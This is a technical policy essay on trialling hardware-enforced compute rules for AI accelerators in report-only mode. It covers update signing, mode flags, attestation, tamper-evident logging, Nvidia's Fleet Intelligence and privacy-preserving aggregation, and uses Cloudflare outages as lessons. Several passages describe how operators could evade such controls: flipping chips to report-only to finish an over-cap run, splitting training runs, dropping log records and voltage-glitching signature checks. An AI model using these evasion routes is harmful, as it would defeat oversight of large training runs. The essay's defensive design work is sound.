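Some rules work by removing the means of breaking them. Petrie and Aarne consider giving developers access to accelerators only through a programming framework (a set of ready-made functions) that lacks the functions forbidden work needs. The framework might require developers to describe the whole computation in advance, which rules out programs that choose their next step based on the data. A developer who wants to write such a program finds no function for it and either redesigns it or gives up. There is no verdict to log because no forbidden request reaches the chip.

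An operator could put the missing function back and record every use of it. That would test a different rule but could still give a useful warning. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, which routes each piece of data to a few specialised parts of the network. Petrie and Aarne note that a standard advance description can't express this routing. The record would show how many customers rely on the function, though not how many could manage without it. Frameworks that check declared values are easier to test. If developers must state the size of a model, the framework can compare the stated size with the limit, log the result and continue.

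Encrypted cluster formation controls which accelerators may work together. Before a job starts, each guarantee processor lists the devices it needs to send data to. In the version with central approval, it sends the list to an outside server, which returns an approval and the devices' public keys. The processor then uses those keys to share a session key with the approved devices, so only they can read its data. The server enforces the rule by withholding the public keys. In report-only mode, it would always supply the keys and log the requests it would have refused.

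Only the approval can run in report-only mode, because the devices can't work without the encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power. If the approval server failed during the trial, legitimate new jobs could not start, as can happen with Gatekeeper. In a decentralised version, the devices find the keys in a local table, and there is no approval decision unless the designers add a separate check.

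Tamper responses are the least suited to report-only testing. When sensors detect that someone is breaking into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may also destroy the chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A report-only setting would need a connection to the mechanism, and an attacker who turned that setting on could open the enclosure without triggering the erasure. In one variant, the device derives its secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall, so damaging the wall destroys the key and there is no separate response to switch off.

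Manufacturers can still measure false alarms by running the sensors, without the destructive parts, on a guarded batch of devices. If one device in 1,000 gave a false alarm each year, a fleet of 20,000 accelerators with the destructive parts installed would lose 20 a year.

### Getting a rule onto the chips

FlexHEG rules reach chips as updates, so a trial can't begin until its update is approved. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, n parties, such as governments, each hold a signing key, and a chip accepts an update only if at least k of them have signed it. The chip ignores signatures from unknown parties and counts each party once. The value of k can depend on the update, so a new rule might need a large majority, while a parameter change within a set range might need a smaller majority.

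Report-only mode complicates this because the flag that switches a rule from reporting to binding looks like a parameter. Suppose nine governments share control, and a new rule needs seven signatures and a parameter change needs five. Seven governments agree to try the operation cap, two of them only because it can't yet stop anything. If the flag counts as a parameter, the other five can make the cap binding without them. Governments that foresee this may refuse the trial. Requiring seven signatures for the switch would protect them, but any three governments could then keep the cap from binding. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from a stricter arrangement in which every member of a small group must sign, so each could veto both the trial and the switch.

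Even a signed update does nothing until operators install it. If installation is voluntary, operators who expect trouble can stay out of the trial, and the rule will look less disruptive in the logs than it is. Participants whose logs show that the rule would have blocked some of their work then have the most reason to avoid the enforcing version. As Aarne and Petrie observe, without forced updates the rules can in effect only become more permissive. A trial can therefore run on voluntary installation, but enforcing the rule afterward requires mandatory updates.

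Licences can force the update by requiring a minimum version, so that a chip without it stops when its current licence ends. Aarne and Petrie get a similar result by giving each update a limited lifetime, perhaps one month for the earliest versions and longer once the software is stable. A chip could therefore stop because it lacks a new rule, even if that rule is still in report-only mode.

Forced updates also take time. Suppose licences last 90 days and observation runs for 60 days once the whole fleet has the trial version. The last chips may install that version on day 90, so observation ends on day 150. If enforcement needs another update, the last chips may not enforce the rule until day 240. With 30-day licences, the same trial would take 120 days.

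### The cost of waiting

At the speed assumed earlier, 20,000 accelerators perform about 6.9 × 10^23 operations a day, and a trial lets them continue past the cap. A run that starts on the day the trial version comes out could reach 1.66 × 10^26 operations by day 240. With 200,000 accelerators, a developer could complete sixteen runs of 10^26 operations in that time.

Suppose that enforcing the untested cap at once would prevent any real violation but cause seven wrongful stops costing $200,000 each, a total of $1.4 million. If a violation would do $100 million of damage, delaying enforcement until after the trial costs less on average as long as the chance of a violation during the trial is below 1.4%. If a violation would do $1 trillion of damage, the chance would have to be below about one in 700,000, and nobody could show that it was that low.

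An authority might skip the trial when a danger is immediate, because a log entry would come too late to help. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argued that preventing violations on the chip is particularly valuable if a single violation could do irreparable damage or leave nobody able to punish it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) likewise suggests that licences could let regulators revoke access to chips in an emergency.

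But a report-only rule can still alert a government, which can respond by other means, such as ordering a cloud provider to end the job. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie reasoned that if verification works almost in real time, a violator would have to gain a decisive advantage within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so that judgement needs revisiting.

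Skipping the trial may also save less time than it seems. If licences last 90 days, an operator can put off even an emergency rule for 90 days. An authority that wants to act within days needs to have short licences in place before the emergency begins. An authority that skips the trial would also be enforcing a rule written in a hurry, which is more likely to have bugs.

The authority can often avoid the wait and still do some testing. Engineers can apply the new rule to logs of past work if the logs contain the inputs it needs. The authority can also enforce a looser cap of 10^27 immediately while it tests the 10^26 cap in report-only mode. The faulty rule that pooled forty customers' jobs produced a total of only 1.04 × 10^26, so it would have stopped none of them under the looser cap. But if a single run just above 10^26 could be catastrophic, the looser cap would not stop it, and the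 authority should enforce the strict cap immediately and accept some wrongful stops.

| Type of rule | Inputs during a trial | Verdict without the action | Fit with report-only mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation cap | Counts and logs from every accelerator involved | Yes | Good, once chips can count reliably |
| Location check | Signals to and from servers at known places | Yes | Good, if the data centre lets the signals through |
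| Workload classifier | Readings that many chips already provide | Yes | Good; one log can test many thresholds |
| Operating licence | Dates and version numbers | Only with a test licence | Partial; the trial has to simulate expiry |
| Framework that checks declared values | Developers' declarations | Yes | Good, once developers make the declarations |
| Framework that lacks a function | None, because nobody can make the request | No | None; logging the function's use tests a different rule |
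| Encrypted cluster formation | Lists of devices that need to communicate | Yes, with central approval | Partial; the encryption has to run for real |
| Tamper response | Sensor readings | Only on devices without the destructive parts | Poor; unsafe on devices that need the protection |

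## Running the unenforced rule on the chip safely

An accelerator that runs the operation cap in report-only mode never halts a job, but it still has to add up the counts, compare the total with the cap and write to a log. This uses processor time, memory and bandwidth, and a badly written rule can use so much that the real work stops. That happened at Cloudflare on 2 July 2019, when a firewall rule in report-only mode stopped most of the traffic on the company's network for 27 minutes.

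### Cloudflare's outage of 2 July 2019

Cloudflare's firewall checks requests to its customers' sites against thousands of rules and blocks those that look like attacks. The new rule was meant to catch malicious scripts. Engineers released it in what Cloudflare calls simulate mode to measure how often it was wrong before it blocked anyone. Graham-Cumming (2019), Cloudflare's chief technology officer, gives a full account in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*.

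The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern that software looks for in text. The slow part of the pattern amounts to `.*.*=.*`, which matches any text, any text again, an equals sign, and then any text. The first two parts can divide the same characters between them in many ways, and the software may have to try every division before it finds a match or gives up. It needs 23 steps to match "x=x", 33 with two x's after the equals sign, 45 with three, and 555 with twenty. These figures fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the equals sign, so 1,000 x's would take about a million steps. A failed match can take even more steps, such as 4,067 for twenty x's with no equals sign.

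The rule went out at 13:42 UTC and used up the capacity of the processors that handled web traffic on machines worldwide. Traffic fell by as much as 82%, according to a notice Cloudflare (2019) posted that day. Engineers first suspected an attack. They identified the firewall as the cause at 14:00 and decided two minutes later to shut it off everywhere, but their login system ran on the same failing network, so they didn't manage it until 14:07. Traffic was back to normal by 14:09.

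Cloudflare released most of its software in stages, first to its own employees, then to a small share of non-paying customers, then to three test locations and finally to everyone. Firewall rules skipped these stages because the company wanted to respond to new attacks within seconds, and its procedure allowed this even for rules that weren't urgent. Tests before a rule's release checked whether it blocked attacks and let ordinary requests through, but they didn't measure processor use. A limit on the processor time of regular expressions would also have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake a few weeks earlier while rewriting the firewall to use less processor time.

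After the outage, Cloudflare restored the limit, inspected all 3,868 firewall rules by hand and set out to add performance measurements to its tests. It also planned to release non-urgent rules in stages and to adopt different matching software. This software tracks all possible matches at once and reads each character only once, so its running time on any text grows only in proportion to the text's length.

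*Contributors, mitigators & risks*, a Surfing Complexity blog post about the outage, points out that the simulated rules ran on the same machines as the enforced ones. A flexHEG device would separate the two kinds of work somewhat better, because its guarantee processor has its own computing power. Petrie and Aarne would like that processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, about 0.5% of the chip's capacity. A runaway rule could use up that 0.5% without affecting the other units.

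If data in the interlock has to wait for a check that never finishes, the accelerator runs out of work. Even a slow check could waste a lot of computing time. Suppose a check adds 50 milliseconds to each one-second training step on one accelerator in a job of 20,000. The other 19,999 have to wait for it, which wastes about as much computing time as leaving 950 accelerators idle.

### The old rule and the new one side by side

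A chip could enforce one rule while its operator tests a replacement, as CSP and App Control already allow. Envoy, a program that routes traffic between online services, also counts the verdicts from the enforced rules and the rules under test separately. Envoy's *Role Based Access Control (RBAC) Network Filter* lists "allowed" and "denied" counters for the enforced rules, and "shadow_allowed" and "shadow_denied" counters for those under test.

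An accelerator could do the same with a cap of 10^27 operations in force and a cap of 10^26 on trial. The guarantee processor would take each case in this order:

1. It collects the inputs once and makes a read-only copy.
2. It evaluates the old rule and acts on the verdict.
3. If the work may go on, it lets the work go on immediately.
4. It evaluates the new rule on the copy, in a separate area of memory that has no connection to the controls for halting a job.
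5. It writes both verdicts to the log.

The separate memory matters when the new rule changes how the chip calculates its inputs. If the faulty cap that pooled forty customers' jobs stored its grouping in the same table as the old rule, the old rule would use the pooled totals too, and the trial would change a rule that already binds. The two rules can more safely share raw counts from each accelerator, provided that the new rule can only read them.

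The new rule runs after the work has moved on, so its result can come late. A five-second delay hardly matters for the operation cap, because 20,000 accelerators perform about 4 × 10^19 operations in that time, less than a millionth of the cap. But if a rule has to approve each operation before it starts, a five-second check would make the accelerator unusable under enforcement. The log should therefore record how long each check took.

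Side-by-side evaluation works less well when the new rule is looser than the old one. If the old cap is 10^26 and the proposed one is 10^27, the chip halts a large job at 10^26, so the new rule can't be tested on the rest of it. The log can show that the new rule would have let the job continue at that point, but not whether the job would later have reached 10^27.

### Limits, crashes and missing verdicts

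The guarantee processor should set fixed limits on the time, memory and bandwidth the new rule can use, and stop the rule if it exceeds any of them. A design presented at the Linux Plumbers Conference shows one way to stop a program stuck in a loop. It applies to extensions that run inside the core of the Linux operating system. The system inserts a harmless memory read into every loop. To cancel an extension, it changes the address so that the next read fails, then uses a table prepared in advance to release any resources the extension was holding.

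The allowance has to suit the largest workloads. If the new rule keeps its own copy of the operation log, at 30 bytes per session, 16 MB of memory holds roughly 530,000 sessions. The rule would then work on small jobs but fail on the very largest, which are the most likely to reach the cap. If interlocks also had to send a second log of 30 MB with their data, every transfer over an 800-gigabit-per-second link would take about 0.3 milliseconds longer. The two rules should therefore share a log where possible.

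A limit can cause an outage if the software doesn't handle exceeding it correctly. Cloudflare's bot detector could load at most 200 "features", the traits it uses to tell automated visitors from people. In November 2025 a faulty file exceeded that number. As Cloudflare (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the newer version of its software crashed instead of refusing the file, and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but scored every visitor zero, so any site that blocked bots would have turned people away.

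If a crash in the unenforced rule brings down the guarantee processor, the rule already in force stops working too. If the software replaces a missing operation count with zero, the log fills up with false "allow" verdicts, and if it replaces a missing licence date with 1 January 1970, every licence looks expired. Besides "allow" and "block", the chip therefore needs a third result, "no verdict", for any check that crashes, exceeds its resource allowance or lacks an input. The record should give the reason, and analysts should never count a "no verdict" as a would-be block.

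Harmless hardware changes can also produce such cases. Some Nvidia GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working normally. The repair changes the measurements the GPU reports about itself, and Nvidia warns that older drivers don't recognise the change, so attestation fails even though nobody has tampered with the device. If a rule treated every failed attestation as a violation, the log would record false violations for repaired chips.

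When the new rule fails repeatedly, say five times in an hour, the guarantee processor should unload it and report that it did. Otherwise restarting the rule could take the chip longer than running it. The operator still has to investigate the failures, because a developer could crash the rule on purpose to keep a large training run out of the log. Three failures that all occur on one customer's largest run would deserve a closer look than a hundred spread over small jobs, which probably come from a bug.

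### A small first group of chips

Even a rule that can't block anything needs a gradual rollout. Cloudflare's outage would have been minor if the rule had first reached only the company's own employees. On accelerators, choosing the first group takes some thought.

It is better to install the new rule on all the accelerators that work on one job, ideally one of the operator's own, than on a random sample of the fleet. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 accelerators runs 100 jobs, each on 1,000 accelerators, and the operator installs the rule on a random 1% of the fleet. The probability that a given job contains none of the chosen accelerators is about 0.99^1000, or 0.004%, so almost certainly every job would include some of them. If the rule slowed those down, it would slow down all 100 jobs. The operator would also learn little, because the operation cap needs counts from every accelerator in a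 job.

A small group may also miss bugs that only unusual cases trigger. In June 2025, a part of Google Cloud that checks requests against policies failed around the world. Google had released the code region by region, but no policy during that rollout used the faulty part. Later someone added a policy with blank fields, which triggered the bug. The system copied that policy to every region within seconds, so the software crashed everywhere despite the code's gradual release, according to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025).

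The operator should give the first group of accelerators some made-up cases as well as real work: a log with a million sessions, a total just above the cap, a missing count and a rule file with blank fields. The group can then grow to perhaps 10,000 accelerators and later to the whole fleet. At each stage, the operator should compare training speed, memory use and crashes with those of similar jobs without the new rule, and have the rule removed automatically if the difference exceeds a fixed limit. A 0.5% slowdown would be a reasonable limit, because Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would notice extra costs of 1 to 2%.

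The mechanism that removes the rule must also work when the network is degraded. Cloudflare's engineers lost five minutes because they had to log in through the system that had failed. The guarantee processor should be able to unload the new rule without waiting for an outside instruction.

### How much the chip should log

The most detailed log would describe every kernel an accelerator runs. A kernel is a small program that does one piece of a computation, such as multiplying two matrices. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each accelerator processes 10 kernels per second and that each description takes 1 KB. That is 10 KB per second per accelerator, or 1 GB per second for a cluster of 100,000 and 10 GB per second for a million, which is more than a solid-state drive can write. They conclude that no single device could store the whole record for a large cluster, so the devices would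 have to analyse it jointly or summarise it as they go.

The chip doesn't need most of this to test the operation cap. Each verdict record takes about 500 bytes, and one record a minute is enough to track a total that takes months to reach the cap. The table applies these figures to 100,000 accelerators running 100 jobs.

| What the fleet logs | Data per second | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every kernel on every accelerator | 1 GB | 86.4 TB |
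| One verdict per accelerator per minute | 0.83 MB | 72 GB |
| One verdict per job per minute | 0.83 KB | 72 MB |

The middle option cuts the load by a factor of 1,200. Ninety days of verdicts take up 65 MB per accelerator, compared with 78 GB for full records, so they fit in the guarantee processor's own memory, which Petrie and Aarne would like to hold months of logs. Logging one verdict per job takes even less space, but if the accelerator responsible for the record fails, the job disappears from the log.

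When the faulty cap reaches its limit during the thirty-fourth customer's job, the record might look like the example below. No accelerator uses this format today.

```
{
  "seq": 48211,
  "time": "2027-03-14T09:26:53Z",
  "device": "acc-07731",
  "rule": "operation-cap",
  "rule_version": 12,
  "rule_hash": "9f2c41...",
  "mode": "report",
  "verdict": "block",
  "reason": "total_reached_cap",
  "withheld_action": "halt_workload",
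  "workload": "w-5521",
  "jobs_counted": 34,
  "total_operations": "1.0000002e26",
  "cap": "1e26",
  "count_may_be_low": false,
  "enforced_version": 11,
  "enforced_verdict": "allow",
  "check_time_us": 180,
  "memory_kb": 1620,
  "records_dropped": 0
}
```

An engineer could spot the bug from the "jobs_counted" field. Expecting one job, or perhaps the original training and one adaptation, the engineer would see that the rule had added up 34. The rule's hash, shortened here, identifies the exact code that produced the verdict. The "count_may_be_low" field covers cases such as a data stream that the interlock would have stopped under enforcement. The last three fields describe the trial itself: how many microseconds the check took, how much memory it used and how many records the chip had to discard.

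A verdict alone often won't be enough to find the cause of an error. When the verdict first changes to "block", the chip could also save the list of sessions behind the total, which takes only 600 KB for a job on 20,000 accelerators. A workload classifier would need different data, such as the last ten minutes of its sensor readings. The chip can keep these in memory and overwrite them unless a would-be block occurs.

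The chip also has to limit how much it logs when something goes wrong. Once a total passes the cap, every later check also returns "block". If 20,000 accelerators each checked ten times a second and logged every result in full, they would write 100 MB per second about a single event. One full record and a running count would be just as useful. Cloudflare had a similar problem in November 2025, when its debugging tools used so much processor time adding details to error reports that they slowed the traffic still getting through.

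### Protecting the mode flag

On Nvidia's current GPUs, the server operator chooses the mode for confidential computing, which shields data while the chip processes it. *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* describes a default for the whole cluster that an administrator can override on any server. Operator control makes sense for a feature that protects the operator and its customers. If the operation cap worked the same way, a developer close to the limit could put its servers into report-only mode, finish the training run and switch enforcement back on.

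Secretly turning enforcement on can be as harmful as secretly turning it off. An operator might test a strict cap of 10^24 to see which jobs it would catch, with no plan to enforce it. An attacker who turned on enforcement could then halt every large job in the fleet without writing any malicious code, because the chips would already contain the rule and the means to act on it.

For both reasons, the guarantee processor should accept a change of mode only if it comes with valid signatures. The signatures have to cover more than the word "enforce". The signed instruction should also include:

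- the rule's hash, so that nobody can use approval of one version to enforce another;
- the devices it applies to;
- a start time, so that all accelerators in a job switch together and those that enforce don't stall those that only report;
- a serial number higher than that of the previous instruction, so that nobody can restore report-only mode by sending an old instruction again.

Existing chips use a similar defence against old firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe devices that keep a version number in secure memory and refuse to run anything older. They also describe attacks that disturb a chip's voltage as it checks a signature, which can make a forged signature pass. Such an attack could also flip a mode flag stored as a single bit. A longer pattern, which the chip reads several times, would be harder to change unnoticed. If the pattern is damaged, the chip should go back to the last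 setting with valid signatures and report the fault.

Turning enforcement off suspends the rule, so it should normally need as many signatures as turning it on. But if a bug is halting legitimate jobs, the operator can't wait weeks for seven governments to sign. A smaller group could be allowed to return one rule to report-only mode for 72 hours, after which enforcement resumes automatically. In that time, 20,000 accelerators perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the cap, while 200,000 perform 21%. The group should not be able to renew the suspension on its own, because repeated renewals would in effect repeal the rule.

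The operator needs one power of its own, to pause a rule that is still in report-only mode. Otherwise, a rule that slows down a cluster could keep doing so until enough governments approve its removal. Pausing it must not affect the enforced rule, and the chip should log who ordered the pause and when. The log would then show whether an operator pauses the trial each time a certain customer's job gets large.

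Even an authorised change can go wrong. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare's engineers switched off a set of firewall test rules that had no effect on customers' traffic. The change went to every server within seconds. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that the off switch had never been used on that type of rule, and that an old bug made the software look for results that no longer existed. About 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles failed for 25 minutes. Cloudflare now has a system that releases such settings gradually, monitors the effects and reverses the change if traffic suffers (Cloudflare, 2026). An accelerator operator should handle a change of mode the same way, and test the switch in both directions on the first group of chips.

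### What a remote verifier should be able to read

A regulator or treaty partner can't inspect every accelerator in person to check whether a rule is in force, so it has to rely on attestation, which current hardware supports in part. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the statements a verifier can get about a GPU, including its model, identity and debugging status, whether it started up securely, and whether its firmware matches the expected version. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes similar checks for network cards, which could contain the guarantee processor.

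If someone starts an Nvidia GPU in "devtools" mode, a weaker mode meant for software developers, the attestation identifies the mode and fails, according to Nvidia. The attestation should identify report-only mode just as clearly, but it should succeed, because that mode is legitimate during a trial. For each rule on the device, the verifier should be able to read the hash and version, the current mode, when that mode took effect, whether the rule is temporarily suspended, and the serial number of the last change.

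The serial number reveals mode changes made between checks, which the current mode alone doesn't show. Suppose a verifier checks a cluster every Monday and reads "enforce" each time, but the serial number has risen from 7 to 9 since the last check. Someone changed the mode twice during the week, perhaps to report-only on Tuesday and back on Sunday. The verifier can then ask for the two signed instructions that changed it. Each weekly status request should contain a fresh random number, which the device includes in its signed answer, so that the operator can't replay last Monday's reply.

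The verifier needs these facts for each accelerator, because a single statement that a cluster "runs the operation cap" could hide 500 devices in report-only mode among 20,000. NVIDIA's attestation result format already provides a separate signed statement for each device alongside an overall result, so a verifier could count the devices in each mode. Access to that count should be limited while only part of a fleet enforces the cap, because a developer who wanted to exceed the cap could use it to find the accelerators that would only report.

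## Collecting logs that are complete, trustworthy and private

Attestation lets a verifier confirm that an accelerator has loaded the operation cap in report-only mode. But if the accelerator then reports no would-be blocks for a month, the verifier can't tell from the log whether every workload stayed below the cap, the chip stopped evaluating the rule, or its reports were lost in transit.

*Signing an audit App Control for Business (WDAC) Policy Doesn't Log Events?* (Cyber Person Man, 2024), a question a Windows administrator posted on a Microsoft forum in November 2024, describes an audit policy that had logged events for months but stopped after the organisation signed it. Windows still listed the policy as signed, authorised and enforced. The administrator withdrew the question eight days later. Someone had accidentally switched off the option that makes a policy cover ordinary programs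 as well as drivers, so the signature wasn't the cause. This is one user's account, but it shows how a valid, active policy can stop checking the programs an administrator wants to know about.

### Telling compliance from a broken log

A chip can make a lack of log entries easier to interpret by sending a heartbeat, a short signed message sent at fixed intervals even when there is nothing to report. If the heartbeat stops, the verifier knows to investigate. But a heartbeat alone would not have helped the Windows administrator, because the policy was loaded and active.

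The heartbeat should therefore include how many cases the chip evaluated and how many ended in each verdict. At one check a minute, an accelerator that worked all day should report 1,440 cases, for example 1,431 "allow", none "block" and nine "no verdict". If it reports zero cases on a busy day, the rule wasn't running.

Sequence numbers reveal missing records. A verifier who receives record 48,210 and then record 48,214 knows that three are missing. If the last records of the day disappear, no later record reveals the gap, so the heartbeat should also include the latest number. The chip has to sign each record together with its number, or an operator could delete one record and renumber the rest.

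The verifier can also plant test cases. For the operation cap, it could send the guarantee processor a made-up operation log totaling 1.01 × 10^26 operations, attached to a dummy workload. The chip should report that it would have blocked the workload, and analysts later subtract that report from the results. Once the cap binds, the same test should halt only the dummy workload.

An operator who can recognise the tests could forward the test records and suppress the real ones. The tests should therefore arrive at unpredictable times, and the chip should encrypt its records before the operator can read them. If an operator randomly drops one in ten records of actions the rule would have blocked, a single test has a 10% chance of exposing this, 20 tests have an 88% chance and 44 tests have a 99% chance.

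| What the verifier receives from a busy accelerator in a day | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The chip lost its connection, or someone stopped the reports |
| Heartbeats, but no cases evaluated | The rule is loaded but not running |
| Heartbeats and 1,440 cases, but a gap in the sequence numbers | Records got lost, or someone removed them |
| Heartbeats and 1,440 cases, but no sign of the planted test | The rule misses violations |
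| Heartbeats, 1,440 cases, no gaps and only the planted test blocked | The rule found no violations |

Even the last row doesn't rule out violations, because a developer who split a training run to evade the cap would get an "allow" verdict every time.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a fleet-wide reporting channel for accelerators, though it doesn't evaluate governance rules. The customer installs a small monitoring program on each server, which sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the program collects data on power, temperature, utilisation, memory, hardware errors and the links between GPUs. The program can't change a server's settings, and its source code is public. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the software can also estimate a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's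 servers.

Once a day, or on request, the service also uses attestation to check that each GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The service monitors the older Hopper chips, including the H100, without attestation.

A pass doesn't guarantee that the reports will keep coming, because the agent runs on the server and not inside the GPU. NVIDIA's *Usage* lists the commands an administrator can use to stop the agent or unenrol the machine. The administrator can also choose which components the agent monitors and set the "compute zone", a label that groups machines by location. These options are reasonable in a maintenance tool, but an operator could use them to evade a rule that relied on the agent's reports.

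Nvidia has gradually made it easier to interpret a machine's failure to report. According to the release notes for its *Fleet Intelligence* service, version 1.3 separated the heartbeat from the export of other data, and version 1.8 added a chart of the share of machines online over the past ten days. An operator can have the service remove machines that have been offline for a long time, and the service keeps a list of the removals. An auditor would need that list, because removing 50 offline machines from a group of 1,000 could raise the share online from 95% to 100%.

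Some bugs Nvidia fixed show how a reassuring reading can be wrong. In one, the error rates on the links between GPUs all appeared as zero. In another, one GPU that the management software couldn't detect stopped the agent from sending the machine's initial inventory. The agent now reports the GPUs it can detect, so a server with eight GPUs may report seven, and someone has to know there should be eight to notice that one is missing. Version 1.7 changed the label on some empty charts from "Nothing Found" to "No error detected", which is true only if the error detection works. Nvidia's *Architecture* notes that when the GPU management software is unavailable, checks that depend on it degrade while others can continue, so a machine can appear to be online while its GPU data is missing.

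Customers can download an Nvidia-signed inventory for audits. Nvidia's *Reports* explains that a valid signature proves that Nvidia's service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't prove that the file covers every machine, because customers can filter the inventory by zone, group or tag before they download it. An auditor therefore needs a separate list of the chips that should be there, such as the manufacturer's sales records.

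Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service in 2025. In early November 2026, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) cited a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to register with the service to become official Nvidia partners. Nvidia extended the requirement to all non-US neoclouds on 30 November. It said that the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that customers could use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that Nvidia's wider compliance programme is a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls.

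Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia's announcement didn't say when the requirement starts, which GPU generations it covers or what happens to operators that refuse. Nvidia also didn't say whether the export-control bureau will get data outside audits. If the requirement includes Hopper chips, their operators will have to report without the integrity check. Nvidia didn't say how many of its chips are in use, so outsiders can't tell what share the 100,000 GPUs represent, but its own cloud alone has hundreds of thousands.

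### Why the enrolled chips are a poor sample

Even data from a hundred thousand chips may misstate how often a rule goes wrong, because the customers who volunteered for Fleet Intelligence may not be typical. They had servers that could reach Nvidia's cloud, and probably staff who pay attention to maintenance. Others may join to get access to chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a hardware company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approved for GPUs.

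In a hypothetical fleet of one million accelerators, 100,000 belong to volunteers. A location check fails for 0.5% of the volunteers' chips, or 500. It would fail for 5% of the others, or 45,000, because many of them sit behind strict firewalls. The failure rate across the whole fleet is therefore 4.55%, about nine times the rate in the volunteers' log. Adding 100,000 more chips from similar volunteers would leave the estimate at 0.5%. A random sample of 1,000 chips from the whole fleet would usually come within about 1.3 percentage points of the true rate.

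Nvidia's new requirement creates a different bias. Neoclouds rent chips to many customers, so a trial of the operation cap on their fleets would probably include many small jobs and few of the largest training runs. The trial might expose mistakes in how the rule groups customers' jobs but would provide little evidence about a five-month run on 20,000 accelerators. Companies that know they are suspected of smuggling may also behave more carefully than usual.

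Smuggled chips are the least likely to be in either group, because smugglers have good reason not to enrol them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believes computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. A location rule tested on enrolled chips would mostly apply to honest owners, so the log could show how much trouble the rule causes them but not how many smugglers it would catch.

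A better trial would pick chips at random from sales records, require their owners to take part, and keep chips that never respond in the results. If 200 of 1,000 chips don't respond and eight of the other 800 fail the check, the failure rate for the whole sample is between 0.8% and 20.8%. Dropping the 200 would give a rate of 1%, but might leave out the chips that are most important to check.

### Keeping the work private

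A complete log can reveal when a company is training a large model, how much computing power it is using and how often its runs fail. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know all of this. A company that expects its records to leak has a good reason to oppose even a report-only trial, which can't stop its work.

One option is to keep the log on the chip and open it only after an incident, such as evidence of an illegal training run. The chip encrypts its records and sends out only heartbeats and a daily hash of the log. If anyone edits the log later, it no longer matches the hash. The operator and the regulator can each hold half of the key, so that neither can read the log alone. An independent party then needs a spare copy of the operator's half in case the operator refuses to cooperate.

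At the logging rate assumed earlier, a year of verdicts takes up about 263 MB per accelerator. The operator must not be able to delete them early. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days by default but lets the customer change the period, which would be too lax for evidence of a violation. Sealed logs also don't suit a trial very well, because nobody will find the bug that pools forty customers' jobs if the logs go unread. Each would-be block therefore has to count as a reason to open the relevant records.

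Another option is to delay the regulator's access. The operator deposits encrypted records with an outside party straight away, and the regulator gets the key six months later, when the model may be public and the details less sensitive. The early deposit prevents the operator from rewriting the log in the meantime. But if the observation period lasts 60 days, analysts can't read the last records until about day 240. It would be better to release the counts promptly and delay only the details.

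If the regulator needs only totals, the chips can use encrypted aggregation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has drawn up the Distributed Aggregation Protocol for this purpose. Each participant splits its number into two random-looking shares and sends them to two servers run by different organisations. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and only the two sums together reveal the total.

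In this small example, three data centres count their would-be blocks. All sums keep only the last two digits, so 61 + 43 = 104 becomes 4.

| | Would-be blocks | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre 1 | 4 | 61 | 43 |
| Data centre 2 | 0 | 27 | 73 |
| Data centre 3 | 3 | 88 | 15 |
| Sum (last two digits) | 7 | 76 | 31 |

The regulator adds 76 and 31 to get 107, then keeps only the last two digits, which gives 7. The 61 that the first data centre sent to Server A is equally compatible with every possible count, because the other share could be anything from 0 to 99. Real systems use much larger numbers.

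The two servers could recover every count if they pooled their shares, so their owners should be organisations unlikely to conspire, such as a regulator and an industry association. The protocol also requires a minimum number of reports in each total, since a total for one data centre would be its count. The servers can check that each hidden number lies within an allowed range, which stops a participant from ruining the total with a huge number, but they can't detect a data centre that reports zero instead of four. To prevent this, the chip has to count the cases and create the shares itself, with attestation to show that it runs the right code.

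The servers can't remove duplicates either. If 20,000 accelerators work on one job and each reports the same would-be block, the total rises by 20,000, so the accelerators have to agree on which of them reports it.

Totals can also hide the reason for an error. The faulty operation cap would add seven would-be blocks to the total, with no sign that it had combined jobs from unrelated customers. The regulator could ask for separate totals based on how many jobs the rule had added together, such as one or two, three to ten, and more than ten. All seven blocks would fall into the last group, which would alert the engineers without identifying any customer.

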